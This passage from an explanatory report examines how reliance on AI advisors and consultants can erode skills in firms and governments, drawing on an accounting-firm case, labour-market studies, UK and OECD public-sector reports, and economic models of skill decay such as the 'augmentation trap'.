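The account is plausible, but the researchers adapted it from an existing template, "shifting the burden," which also fits a tired person who drinks coffee instead of sleeping. They did not measure how strongly any step affects the next. Practicing accountants who reviewed the model found it useful, but their recognizing the pattern does not show that the model has the causes right.

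Part of the loss may come from lack of time rather than complacency. Amy said people were so busy they didn't look into things until they had to. If she was right, warning staff against complacency would achieve little unless they also got time to practice. Managers may also knowingly let a skill decline because the time saved seems worth more than the skill, a choice economists have modeled.

### Learning the task again

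The accountants recovered partly by studying the old program's reports. They could still open the program to view past clients' records, so they copied its reports into spreadsheets, worked backwards to see how it had reached the figures, and compared its results with their own. They also studied the tax rules, solved difficult cases together and wrote manuals for their colleagues. The firm sent them on courses run by the chamber of commerce, this time making attendance compulsory, and hired the vendor's consultants for the hardest cases.

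By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving, though again nobody tested them. The recovery took a lot of staff time. Sue, who had previously done mostly basic accounting, now spent most of her time on fixed assets. AccComp tried to add some automation to the new system, but still expected its accountants to understand the task.

The firm was also lucky to have years of correct reports to learn from, a vendor that was still in business, and Sue, who had once known how to do the work. The ministry could find recovery harder, because its old AI-written assessments contain conclusions about suppliers that nobody can verify by redoing a calculation. Its analysts might learn to imitate the assessments without learning how to judge a supplier.

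### How fast organizations forget

The accounting case can't show how quickly the skill disappeared. Economists have estimated how quickly manufacturers lose know-how they built up through production, which is called organizational forgetting. In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), Benkard studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Aircraft usually take less labor to build as a factory gains experience. At Lockheed, the labor hours per plane fell at first but rose again after production slowed in the 1970s.

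Benkard treated the factory's experience as a stock that grows with each aircraft and shrinks with time. If $E_t$ is the stock at the start of a month, $q_t$ the number of aircraft built that month and $\delta$ the share of experience that survives the month, then

$$E_{t+1} = \delta E_t + q_t.$$

The factory kept an estimated 96% of its experience from one month to the next ($\delta \approx 0.96$). If it built nothing for a year, it would lose roughly 39% of that experience, since $0.96^{12}$ is about 0.61.

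An organization can forget in this sense even if no individual does, because experienced workers leave or move to other jobs. The figure does not separate the effect of these departures from that of people getting out of practice. An office could also easily forget faster or slower than an aircraft factory.

The equation is still useful for thinking about an office with an AI advisor, provided that $q_t$ counts only the work people do themselves. The ministry's unit may issue more assessments than ever while its analysts work out almost none of them, so its experience could shrink.

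### Where senior staff come from

An organization trains juniors to replace the experience it loses, and this works only if the juniors are worth their salaries while they learn. The ministry's recruits earned their salaries by assessing the simple suppliers, and senior analysts corrected their work.

If an AI writes the simple assessments, the ministry has much less reason to hire the people who would have written them. If it hires them anyway but has them edit the AI's drafts, they may never learn the work as thoroughly as their predecessors did. At AccComp, Amy and another accountant who arrived around the same time as the program never learned fixed-asset accounting as thoroughly as Sue had.

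In *The Capability Transfer*, Catrinescu (2026) argues that newcomers can become experts only by practicing on work the AI doesn't cover, which tends to require the most judgment. The paper's forecasts depend heavily on the assumptions of its formal model, but this argument does not. Catrinescu also quotes Caosun and Aral's point that a training pipeline needs experienced people who can teach. If senior staff lose their skill, newcomers who already have less work to practice on also lose their teachers.

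The damage takes years to appear. Suppose the ministry hires two recruits a year, and one of them stays and becomes a senior analyst after eight years. If it stops hiring for three years, it will still gain one senior analyst a year from earlier recruits. Then, about eight years after the freeze began, it will go three years without gaining any. Recruits hired at that point would take another eight years to become senior analysts. The ministry could hire experienced analysts from elsewhere, but only if other institutions had kept training them.

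### Young workers in AI-exposed occupations

The best-known evidence that this pipeline is narrowing comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which analyzed monthly American payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million workers up to June 2026. The paper sorted occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of the work language models could take over.

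Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others ($1 - 0.89/1.10 \approx 0.19$). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Young workers in exposed jobs were not leaving or losing them more often than before, so the gap came from reduced hiring, which is consistent with a narrowing pipeline.

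The size of the gap depends heavily on the data and the comparison. The table shows the difference in employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| Comparison | Difference in growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Payrolls, November 2022 to June 2026 | −18 |
| The same, adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation | −9 |
| Payrolls, 2022 to 2024 | −13 |
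| National survey, 2022 to 2024 | −2 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, but it is hard to know whether to adjust. The pandemic may have harmed graduates' prospects for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the smaller figure is better. But AI may be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, and then the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

The national survey's figure is small enough to be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services the two sources nearly agree, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, the group that includes ministries. There the payrolls show a gap of 7 points, while in the survey young people's employment grew 25 points *more* in the most exposed occupations. A change in how the survey weights its respondents explains part of that difference. The payroll data don't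 establish that governments have stopped hiring juniors.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline. Exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic, so some of the later fall could have been a return to normal. That would not explain why they kept falling for more than three years after November 2022, when they were already back at roughly their earlier position. The gap also persisted after adjustments for remote work and interest rates.

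Other economists put more weight on the business cycle. According to the OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026), evidence from its mostly wealthy member countries does not show that AI is responsible for young people's worsening job prospects. In its yearly employment report, the OECD says unemployment among recent graduates had been rising relative to everyone else's since before the pandemic. It found no turning point between mid-2023 and early 2024, when by its dating firms began using language models intensively. Occupations exposed to AI are common in industries that cut hiring quickly when the economy weakens, and employers tend to cut entry-level jobs first. The OECD also mentions longer-term causes, such as companies moving digital work abroad.

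This is good evidence against AI as the main cause of the problem, but weaker evidence against a smaller or gradual effect. The OECD used firms' hiring of people with AI skills to infer when they adopted language models, but an office can buy a chatbot without hiring specialists. A slow change also might not produce a visible turning point. The OECD calls its conclusion preliminary.

In *Youth employment amidst cooling labour demand*, Chaloupka and Dias da Silva (2026) of the European Central Bank compared employment among 15- to 24-year-olds in the euro area with what economic growth would normally predict. The recent weakness was roughly as expected after a period of unusually strong hiring. The clearest exception was information and communication technology, where youth employment fell by 18.6% between early 2023 and early 2026, more than the sector's own slowdown could explain. Chaloupka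 and Dias da Silva conclude that the evidence is not yet sufficient to attribute the pattern to AI or remote work.

AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some technical and professional occupations, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Whatever the cause, a drop in junior hiring means fewer experienced people in the 2030s. The cause matters more for whether hiring recovers, because employers usually resume hiring after a slowdown but may not if AI has taken over the work they used to give to juniors.

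## What is known about governments that depend on advisors, human or AI?

Critics of the consulting industry have long argued that government officials lose skill by relying on consultants, but few researchers have tested the claim. If it is true, officials could plausibly lose skill by relying on AI too, because a management consultancy fills much the same role in a ministry as an AI advisor.

### The argument against consultants

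Mazzucato and Collington argue in *The Big Con* that governments now rely so heavily on consultancies that they no longer develop their own abilities. According to *Book review* (Radanović, 2024), the book's central question is what happens to an organization's brain when someone else is "doing the doing."

The reasoning is close to Bainbridge's. Officials learn to run a large program by running one. If a consultancy does it for them, the firm's staff gain the experience and take it with them when the contract ends. The department is then less able to run the next program or judge a consultancy's proposal, so it hires consultants again. Scholars call the result "hollowing out." Social Europe's *Consultants and the crisis of capitalism* cites a Conservative peer in Britain who complained in 2020 that giving consultants the "most challenging, fulfilling, and crunchy issues" was infantilizing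 the civil service.

Most of the support for the argument that relying on consultants weakens governments comes from individual cases. *Policy Consultancy in Comparative Perspective*, a book of country studies, describes empirical work on policy consultants as scarce, with little quantitative data. Cases also leave it unclear whether the weakness or the reliance came first. In South Africa, a commission gathered detailed evidence on consultants in two state institutions. GI ACE's *As Bain leaves South Africa, what have we learned about consultancies* reports that a shortage of capacity had increased the need to hire consultants for work the state should have done itself. A government may therefore depend on consultants because it is already weak, whether or not they weaken it further.

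### What happened in English hospitals

The best quantitative evidence contradicts part of the argument. In *Beyond hollowing out*, Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues studied 125 English public hospitals over six years and found that hospitals with more managers spent more on consultants. They did not find that hospitals spending more on consultants ended up with fewer managers, as we would expect if consultants replaced a hospital's own managers.

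They think managers are the consultants' customers, though the usual story treats them as victims. A manager can hire consultants for extra expertise, to win an argument with the doctors, or to have someone to blame for an unpopular decision, and a larger group of managers has more power to hire them. But hospitals where a larger share of the managers did internal consulting, such as planning and leading change projects, bought less outside advice, perhaps because those managers could do the work themselves, or because they saw consultants as rivals and kept them out.

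This is good evidence that consultants did not displace managers in these hospitals. It is much weaker evidence about the managers' skill, because the researchers looked at how many managers a hospital had and what roles they held, not how well they could do the consultants' work. People can keep their jobs while losing much of their ability, as in the ministry's Unit C.

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers is less favorable to consultants. In *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency*, Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues followed English hospital trusts for four years and found that those spending more on consultants were less efficient. The difference was small. According to Warwick Business School, the inefficiency cost the average trust £10,600 a year on top of roughly £1.2 million in consulting fees, though a minority of trusts became more efficient.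 Struggling hospitals may be more likely to hire consultants, which would produce the same correlation.

Hospitals also seem to find consultants hard to give up. *Research finds NHS use of management consultants* (2021), a University of Bristol release, describes a "consultancy habit" in the National Health Service, and the underlying paper refers to "demand inflation." The researchers had not yet established the cause. Hospitals may rehire consultants because they have lost skills of their own, or because they were pleased with the consultants' work.

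### Bringing the work back in house

Australia's federal government has set up its own consultancy, Australian Government Consulting. *Are consultants really just a waste of human skin?* (2025), a blog's repost of a press article, reports that the consultancy had 32 staff after almost two years. It had completed almost 30 projects for 13 federal agencies, replacing almost $7 million of work by outside firms.

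The $7 million is what the outside firms would have charged, so the government's net saving depends on what the unit cost. The $7 million comes to less than $220,000 for each of the current staff over the whole period, which might not leave much after salaries. But the unit was also meant to build up skills in the public service, and looking for work that is "rare but repeatable" is a sensible way to do that. A central team that helps a different agency reorganize each year might get good at it, which no agency can do by reorganizing itself once a decade.

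The experience then stays within the government, but not necessarily within the agency that asked for help. An agency that hands its strategy to the central unit gets no more practice than one that hands it to a private firm. The published figures cover projects and dollars, so they don't measure whether anyone in the 13 agencies learned anything.

*Lessons learned* (2025), from the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, puts central government's spending on consultants at about £1.36 billion in 2022–23, down from £1.57 billion the year before, but cautions that the true figure could be significantly higher. The government announced that it would halve this spending in 2025–26. City AM's *Why Labour can't kick Whitehall's consultancy habit* quotes a consultant at Source Global Research, who says that much of the money goes on complex work for which the public sector lacks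 people. If so, a department has to hire or train someone who can do the work before it can stop buying the advice.

The National Audit Office tells departments to avoid becoming dependent on consultants by repeatedly hiring them for the same tasks. But it found that the government collects data on what it spends on consultants, not on how it uses them, so departments can't reliably see which gaps in their own skills they keep paying outsiders to fill. In a survey of officials, most of whom handle contracts or hire consultants, 86% said that consultants made a valuable contribution. They may well be right, but their answer doesn't measure the skills of their own staff.

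### How an AI advisor differs from a consultancy

A consulting project costs enough that somebody has to approve it, and Britain's Ministry of Defence asks teams to show in a business case that they considered their own staff first. An analyst can have an AI draft an assessment for almost nothing, without a business case. In the English hospitals, managers decided how much advice to buy, but each analyst can decide several times a day whether to use AI, and a manager may never notice how much of the work has moved to it.

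An AI advisor is also always available. The British government, by contrast, defines a consultant as someone who works for a limited time on a defined task and stays out of the department's everyday business. In practice the distinction is less clear, because firms increasingly sell advice, services and temporary staff in a single contract. But a department that hires consultants to plan a reorganization usually keeps its routine casework, and its junior staff go on learning from it, whereas AI systems take over routine drafting and summarizing first. So even solid evidence that consultants don't harm officials' skills would be only weak evidence that AI doesn't.

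Governments can choose among many consultancies, and two firms might give different advice. Fewer companies supply the leading AI models. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) mentions reliance on commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Mistral's Le Chat. If most of a government's departments use the same model, they may make the same mistakes, and an outage would affect them all at once. Some governments run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on their own machines. This makes them less dependent on a single vendor, but their analysts could still be unable to work without a model.

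Consultants can teach officials what they know. The National Audit Office wants contracts to specify which skills officials should acquire and how, with the teaching spread over the whole project instead of left to a bundle of documents at the end. Officials and consultants now often work in mixed teams, which should help. Officials also have a reason to understand the work before a consultant leaves, but an AI advisor creates no such deadline. It can explain its reasoning at any hour, which few consultants would do, but this only helps if people read the explanations, and the Finnish accountants rarely opened the ones they had.

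### AI in the British civil service

In 2023, a British government office estimated that AI could automate almost a third of the civil service's tasks, according to the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Harder, better, faster, stronger*. A government team called the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence has since given officials several AI assistants it built. *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes how three of these assistants worked in early 2025.

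Redbox summarized policy documents, including the submissions in which officials advise ministers, and had more than 1,000 users in two departments. Users could upload their own files for context. In a public demonstration, it analyzed a document about electricity grid problems and summarized a regulator's ideas for fixing them. Parlex searched what members of parliament had said in debates, questions and committees to help officials plan a bill's passage. Consult grouped and summarized responses to public consultations. The government says Consult was a thousand times faster than human analysts.

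That figure measures only speed, not what officials learn from reading the responses themselves. An official who reads several hundred responses from landlords and tenants, for example, finds out which objections recur and who is likely to fight the policy. If she reads only a summary, she may learn little of this. The summary may still be worth having, since no one has time to read 50,000 responses carefully.

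The OECD notes that Britain and Australia both evaluated government-wide trials of Microsoft Copilot. The evaluations produced early findings on productivity and users' experience. These findings matter to a finance ministry, but they would not show whether an official who had used Copilot for a year could still write a good submission without it.

The Institute for Government supports the use of AI in policymaking but sees a paradox. Officials will increasingly contribute by correcting the AI's drafts and adding what it doesn't know, such as how hospitals really respond to a new target. Both tasks require expertise, which officials have traditionally begun to acquire by gathering and summarizing information, work that AI now does quickly. Without that grounding, an official sent to collect inside knowledge would not know where to look or how to interpret what she heard.

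Some of the weaknesses the institute saw in AI, such as a tendency to give standard answers, have probably become less serious since early 2025. But better models don't remove the paradox, because they also take over more of the junior work. The institute also suggests that checking an AI's draft is similar to checking a colleague's. An important difference is that a junior colleague learns from the corrections and may one day run the unit.

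Urban (2025), in *Policy professionals may face a skills gap in AI-augmented future*, says that Britain's civil service was not especially good at building expertise even before AI. Officials change jobs too quickly, and the service could value subject knowledge more highly. Urban suggests reserving some basic tasks for junior officials and testing other ways to teach them, such as a period working on the front line of a public service. High turnover also makes the effect of AI harder to detect. If a policy team knows less about housing in 2028 than it did in 2023, the cause may be AI, or the people who knew about housing may have moved to other teams.

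### What governments measure

The OECD's survey of digital government covers 36 of its member countries, but not Germany or the United States. Most of the data are from 2023 and 2024, so adoption has probably increased since then.

| What the government reported | Countries, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Uses AI in at least one area of its work | 35 |
| Uses generative AI to support public servants, for example in drafting or search | 20 |
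| Uses generative AI to help draft policy documents | 13 |
| Trains staff to use AI in policymaking | 13 |
| Audits AI systems after deployment | 11 |
| Has studied the impact of any use of AI, financial or otherwise | 10 |
| Has a dedicated strategy for digital skills in the public sector | 6 |

Half of the governments said they based decisions to adopt AI on evidence of possible savings or efficiency, but only 28% had studied the impact of at least one use. The OECD asks what evidence the governments without such studies were relying on.

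The six countries in the last row are Australia, Austria, Chile, Israel, Italy and Portugal. Most of the others include digital skills in a broader plan. The OECD's *Governing digital investment and capabilities to deliver at scale* (2026) extends the worry about consultants to outside technology suppliers. Governments that rely too much on these suppliers lose the knowledge they need to say what they want and judge whether they are getting it. A digital-skills strategy can help with that, but it does less for the ministry's analysts, who could become excellent at using and supervising AI while forgetting how to read a company's accounts.

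*Public sector AI productivity claims 'require more robust evidence'* (Markson, 2026) reports on a briefing from the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in Britain. The institute found that most studies of AI in the public sector look at time or cost savings and ignore other outcomes, including whether the institution has become more capable. It also criticized the technology industry's involvement in research, the selective use of favorable results and the lack of long-term studies of AI use. It warns that a single estimate can influence decisions to spend billions and to replan the work of thousands of civil servants.

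A measure of time saved can count a loss of skill as a gain. If an analyst stops checking the supplier's accounts and just signs the draft, she finishes sooner, and the study records a larger saving. If she lost the ability to check them, that would show up only later, and only if someone tested her. The institute recommends tracking institutional capacity and error rates alongside time and cost, which would be a clear improvement.

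*Banking AI Gains Without Hollowing Workforce Capabilities* comes closest to addressing whether institutions check for skill loss. Five master's students at the London School of Economics wrote it after discussing future skills with a small group of Bank of England staff. They observe that central banks, regulators and government bodies have worked hard to teach staff to use AI safely, but that few appear to monitor whether existing skills are decaying. Many list the skills staff should have, but this doesn't test whether staff have them. The piece is a reflection rather than a survey and doesn't say how many institutions the students looked at, but nothing in the OECD's figures contradicts their observation.

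The students also describe how delegation can go wrong without anyone intending it. An AI often gets work to about 90% of the required standard, which feels finished. People may stop there, although the last 10% is frequently where they would have exercised judgment. Experienced staff often disagree about which tasks they can safely hand over, and the answer changes as the models improve, so the students advise institutions to keep revisiting the question. They acknowledge that their argument rests mainly on the wider literature.

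No government appears to have published a test of its officials' unaided performance before and after they began using AI, though one may have run such a test privately. In Just Security's *AI's Hidden National Security Cost*, a former American defense official argues that generative AI could weaken the critical thinking of national security staff, but the supporting evidence comes from studies of other people, including the Polish endoscopists. In *Complementarity, Augmentation, or Substitutivity?* (2025), Resh, Ming and colleagues had a language model rate how AI would affect the skills required in several hundred federal occupations. The model predicted that AI would mostly support or change people's work and seldom replace it. This forecast is based on documents such as job descriptions, so it doesn't measure what any federal employee can do.

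Time is also running out to collect a baseline, because once nearly everyone in a unit uses AI, no one can measure how they would have performed had they never used it. A ministry could still compare its staff's unaided work with its own assessments from before 2022, if it could find cases of similar difficulty.

### How the public reacts

The public also has a stake in whether officials can manage without AI. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, ran a survey experiment with 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and bail risk assessment. In some descriptions human officials did the work, and in others AI did it, with an explanation of the advantages. The rest included the same advantages and a warning that the government might become dependent on AI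 and lose human capacity, that people might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

Telling people only about the benefits of AI raised their average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised their sense of losing control over important decisions by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Adding the warning about dependence had a much larger effect. After that warning, 82% of responses showed a sense of lost control, compared with 45% for human officials, and trust fell below the level for human officials. After each of the three warnings, between 66% and 71% of people wanted the government to use less AI.

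Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success." AI wins support at first because it makes government work better, then loses it as people become aware of what the government has given up. The experiment supports the initial gain better than the later loss. Participants answered immediately after reading a warning written by the researchers, but in real life people might never see such a warning, or might get used to the idea.

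The three warnings also had nearly identical effects on the sense of control, although they described quite different problems, so people may have been reacting to bad news about AI in general rather than to the loss of human capacity. The descriptions of human officials included no warning, and a paragraph about a tax office that could no longer function without its consultants might have alarmed people just as much. No participant read about a government that used AI but kept staff who could take over from it, so the experiment can't show how much of the lost confidence such a fallback would restore.

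## Why would a well-informed manager let skill run down?

The managers of the Finnish accounting firm found out that their accountants had lost a skill only after they had replaced the program. Several economic models from 2026 suggest that better information might not have prevented the loss. In these models, a manager can foresee exactly how much skill workers will lose by using an AI and still choose to use it, because the benefits come before the loss.

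### One manager and one worker

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, imagine a manager who decides how much of a worker's job to hand to an AI. The worker's output at any moment is

$$(1-u)S + (\alpha + \beta S - \gamma u)\,u.$$

Here $u$ is AI use, from 0 (none) to 1 (the AI does everything), and $S$ is the worker's skill, measured by what she would produce without AI. The first term is her own contribution, which shrinks as the AI takes over. The second is what the AI adds, of which $\alpha$ is the same for every user and $\beta S$ depends on the user's judgment. The term $\gamma u$ reflects diminishing returns, since people hand over the easiest tasks first. Filling in a standard report has a high $\alpha$ and a low $\beta$, while advising a client on strategy has a low $\alpha$ and a high $\beta$.

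Her skill changes at the rate

$$\kappa\bar{S}(1-u) - \kappa S,$$

where $\bar{S}$ is her full skill, the level she would reach by always working alone, and $\kappa$ is the speed at which she learns and forgets. If $u$ stays constant, her skill settles at $\bar{S}(1-u)$, so an analyst who hands over half her work ends up with half her full skill.

The manager maximizes total output over time but gives less weight to later output. The discount rate, $\delta$, measures how much less. If $\delta$ is 0.1, output ten years away counts for 37% as much as output today. If $\delta$ is 0.5, output only two years away counts for 37%, and output ten years away for less than 1%. Caosun and Aral give a manager who expects to stay three years a $\delta$ of 0.33, and a worker planning a ten-year career a $\delta$ of 0.1.

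### A worked example

Suppose that $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\bar{S}$ all equal 1 and that $\kappa$ is 0.3 per year. Without AI, the worker produces 1. With it, the output formula simplifies to $S + u - u^2$, and the manager's best choice is

$$u = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\kappa}{\delta+\kappa}\right).$$

This choice doesn't depend on the worker's current skill, so the manager has no reason to change it later.

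| | Patient manager ($\delta = 0.1$) | Impatient manager ($\delta = 0.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| AI use, $u$ | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Output at the start | 1.109 | 1.215 |
| Output in the long run | 0.984 | 0.902 |
| Skill in the long run | 0.875 | 0.688 |
| Years until output falls below 1 | 6.9 | 3.9 |

Both managers know this in advance. The impatient one raises output by 21% immediately and accepts a permanent loss of about 10%, most of which comes so far in the future that he gives it almost no weight. At his discount rate, the AI raises the total value of present and future output by about 10%. Only a manager who didn't discount the future at all would leave the AI switched off.

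The manager keeps the AI on even after output has fallen below 1, because switching it off would immediately cut output from 0.902 to 0.688, and regaining half of the lost skill would take 2.3 years. A successor with the same discount rate would therefore keep it on too.

The loss of skill is also larger than the drop in output suggests. Under the impatient manager, output ends up about 10% lower than before the AI, but what the worker can do alone is 31% lower. If the ministry's vendor withdrew its system for a month, an analyst in this position would recover less than one percentage point of her skill in that time.

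### When the loss becomes a trap

Accepting lower long-run output isn't necessarily a mistake. A worker with a $\delta$ of 0.1 who chooses her own AI use also picks 0.125, and by her own reckoning she is 1.6% better off over time than without AI. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only when the worker ends up worse off over her whole career, by her own reckoning, than if the AI had never arrived. That can't happen to a worker who chooses for herself, since she could choose not to use it.

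A worker can fall into the trap when a manager less patient than she is chooses how much she uses AI. In the example, this happens if the manager's $\delta$ is above 0.3, because he then sets AI use at more than twice the level she would have chosen. A manager with a $\delta$ of 0.5 leaves her about 2% worse off. The trap can also arise with an equally patient manager if her skill is worth something to her outside this job, for example by helping her find another.

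The average loss here is small, but a tool that substitutes for skill (a $\beta$ below 1) can split a team into skilled and unskilled workers. The least skilled workers gain most from the AI, use it most and lose skill fastest, which makes them rely on it even more. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, workers who start below about a third of their full skill eventually lose all of it, while those who start above that level reach full skill. The threshold is higher when the manager is more impatient, so an impatient manager can cause a junior who would otherwise have reached full skill to lose it instead.

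### When the AI can fail

In Caosun and Aral's model, the AI never fails, so skill matters only for everyday output. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) adds the possibility of failure. Over two periods, a firm decides how much to involve a worker who is worse at the job than the AI. Involving her lowers output now but builds skill that the firm can use when the AI fails.

They distinguish the AI's capability (how good its work is when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions). If workers can't leave, a more reliable AI gives the firm less reason to maintain their skill. A more capable AI makes no difference, because the worker's skill matters only when the AI is down. The firm gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, who have the most to learn and add the least to the wage bill. It gives them only enough practice to make them a useful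 fallback.

Reliability also makes skill harder to keep. Let $f$ be the probability that the AI fails, $l$ the rate at which workers learn and $r$ the rate at which their skill erodes. To keep her skill level, a worker must be involved in a share of the work equal to

$$\frac{r}{r + l f}.$$

In one example from Singh and colleagues, $l$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 0.3. At those rates, she must be involved in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% if it fails 5% of the time. This is close to Bainbridge's irony, since people get less practice at handling failures when failures are rarer.

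The firm's choices change if workers are free to leave. Singh and colleagues assume that employers pay standard wages, so workers choose between jobs partly by how much they will learn. A firm then has a reason to give practice to its more skilled workers, those just short of the AI's standard, because involving them reduces output only slightly and extra skill is worth most to them. Beginners may get the least practice. Under these conditions, a more capable AI leads to more practice, while a more reliable one can lead to more or less.

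Firms also risk training people for their rivals. If workers pay little attention to what a job would teach them, firms train less than they would if nobody could leave. In one example with two identical firms, one ends up training its workers and the other doesn't. The second earns 3.6% more because it benefits from skills the first has paid for. The AI in that example initially fails 72% of the time, so the result shows only that such free-riding is possible.

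Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, find that if an unreliable AI's good answers get better but it fails just as often, people may cut their effort so much that average output falls. An institution that judged a new version only by its good answers would miss this fall in output.

### Why dependence can outlast its cause

Caosun and Aral's manager plans ahead, but the people in Huang and Vishnoi's *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) simply delegate more when the AI's work looks better than their own and less when it looks worse. If someone always delegated the same share of her tasks, her skill would settle at the same level regardless of where it started. When the share depends on results, she ends up either doing everything herself with full skill or delegating everything with no skill.

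Which one she reaches depends on where she starts. Take a person exactly as skilled as the AI, with both at level $a$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $d$ be the strength of forgetting relative to learning. She slides into dependence if the share of tasks she delegates at the start is above

$$\frac{1-a}{1-a+da}.$$

With $d$ equal to 2, the limit is 33% if both are at level 0.5 and 11% if both are at level 0.8. At any given level of human skill, a better AI lowers the limit. It can also make delegation seem beneficial for longer, so two analysts with nearly the same habits could look equally productive for a long time before their skills diverged.

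Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, studies a population whose members tend to copy more successful colleagues. The payoff from working alone depends on a person's skill and is at most 1, while the payoff from working with AI is the same for everyone. In one set of simulations, the AI payoff was 0.6 and most people worked without AI. Lambiotte then raised the AI payoff to 1.2, as a spell of low prices might, and later returned it to 0.6. When the increase lasted 15 time units, the population always went back to working mostly without AI. When it lasted 17, the population stayed with AI in all 20 runs. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, 17 time units is roughly four months.

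Dependence persists because a person who goes back to working alone gets only the results her reduced skill can produce. She is likely to return to the AI before she has relearned enough to do well, and her colleagues see little reason to copy her. Although she lost nothing by adopting the AI, she loses a lot when she stops using it, and the loss grows the longer she has used it.

Lambiotte also let people learn and forget at different speeds. Without random experimentation, a dependent population returned to working alone only when the payoff from AI fell below a threshold. Doubling the speed of relearning raised that threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, while the speed of forgetting had no effect on it. Faster forgetting shortened the period of cheap AI needed to create lasting dependence, from 37 time units at the slowest rate tested to 11 at the fastest. Retraining should therefore help people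 return to working alone, while tools that keep their users engaged mainly delay lasting dependence.

Average skill did not predict the outcome well. In populations with the same average, skill held by people still working without AI contributed about three times as much to a return as skill held by AI users. For the ministry, a few analysts who still do whole assessments themselves might be worth more than the same amount of skill spread among people who no longer use it.

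In Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues' *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar work with it, which gives some of them a reason to go back to working without AI. More varied AI output weakens that reason and can make dependence harder to reverse.

An office, unlike a crowd of people copying one another, has a head who can order everyone to work without AI for a month. But the analysts would begin that month with whatever skill they had left, and the minister's office would get worse assessments before it got better ones.

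### Knowledge that everyone shares

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a whole society. A good decision needs general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and knowledge of the particular case, such as how much risk an investor can bear. People usually learn both at once, and some of what they learn becomes available to everyone. A summary by the Stone Center, the MIT research center that published the paper, gives the example of a software engineer who solves a rare problem and posts the solution on a public forum, where most of the benefit goes to other people (*Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?*, 2026).

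When an AI gives people good advice about their own cases, they have less reason to study. Each of them may decide better today, but together they add less to general knowledge, which needs constant renewal as the world changes. As general knowledge shrinks, studying one's own case becomes less worthwhile, so people study even less. If the AI is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply enough, general knowledge eventually disappears. Personal advice is then of little use, because nobody knows enough to apply it. Moderately accurate AI can therefore leave people better off than very accurate AI. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest limiting the accuracy of the advice. According to the Stone Center, this would begin with a temporary moratorium.

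That is a drastic proposal to base on a theoretical model. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the result depends on how sharply people reduce their effort, which nobody has measured, and that the remedy is politically infeasible. It also criticizes the assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge. That assumption is hard to defend in science, and Acemoglu and colleagues themselves mention AI's role in designing new proteins. They also analyze a version in which AI generates some knowledge. Knowledge then stops falling before it reaches zero, but the same forces remain unless the AI's knowledge is a perfect substitute for people's. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that the model has no overlapping generations, so older people can't pass on what they know.

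A total collapse seems unlikely, but the underlying problem could easily occur on a smaller scale. When one of the ministry's analysts learns how transformer makers hide their debts, her colleagues benefit too, but she may get no credit. The ministry can correct this more easily than a society can because it can require people to learn and to share what they find. The Stone Center says AI erodes shared knowledge where training is mandatory but doesn't eliminate it.

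### How much depends on the assumptions?

Caosun and Aral assume that people learn and forget at the same rate. They say that unequal rates don't change their qualitative results, but unequal rates can change what happens in a particular case. The table shows the results of the worked example for different rates of forgetting, with the learning rate kept at 0.3 and each manager choosing the best level of AI use.

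| Speed of forgetting | Long-run output, patient manager | Long-run output, impatient manager |
|---|---|---|
| Half the speed of learning | 1.043 | 1.003 |
| Same speed | 0.984 | 0.902 |
| Twice the speed of learning | 1 (uses no AI) | 0.816 |

If people forget slowly, the loss of output disappears, even though both managers use more AI than before. If they forget quickly, the patient manager leaves the AI off, while the impatient one permanently loses 18% of output.

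The speed at which people lose and relearn skill also matters. A $\kappa$ of 0.3 means a person who stops practicing loses half of her skill in 2.3 years. Frigerio and colleagues cite research on disuse that implies this takes weeks to months for cognitive skills. If it took six months, and people relearned equally fast, the impatient manager would set AI use at only 0.13 and output would end at 0.98. He would be more careful because the damage would arrive while he still cared about it. The trap is therefore mainly a danger for skills that take years to build and lose, which may well include an analyst's judgment of suppliers.

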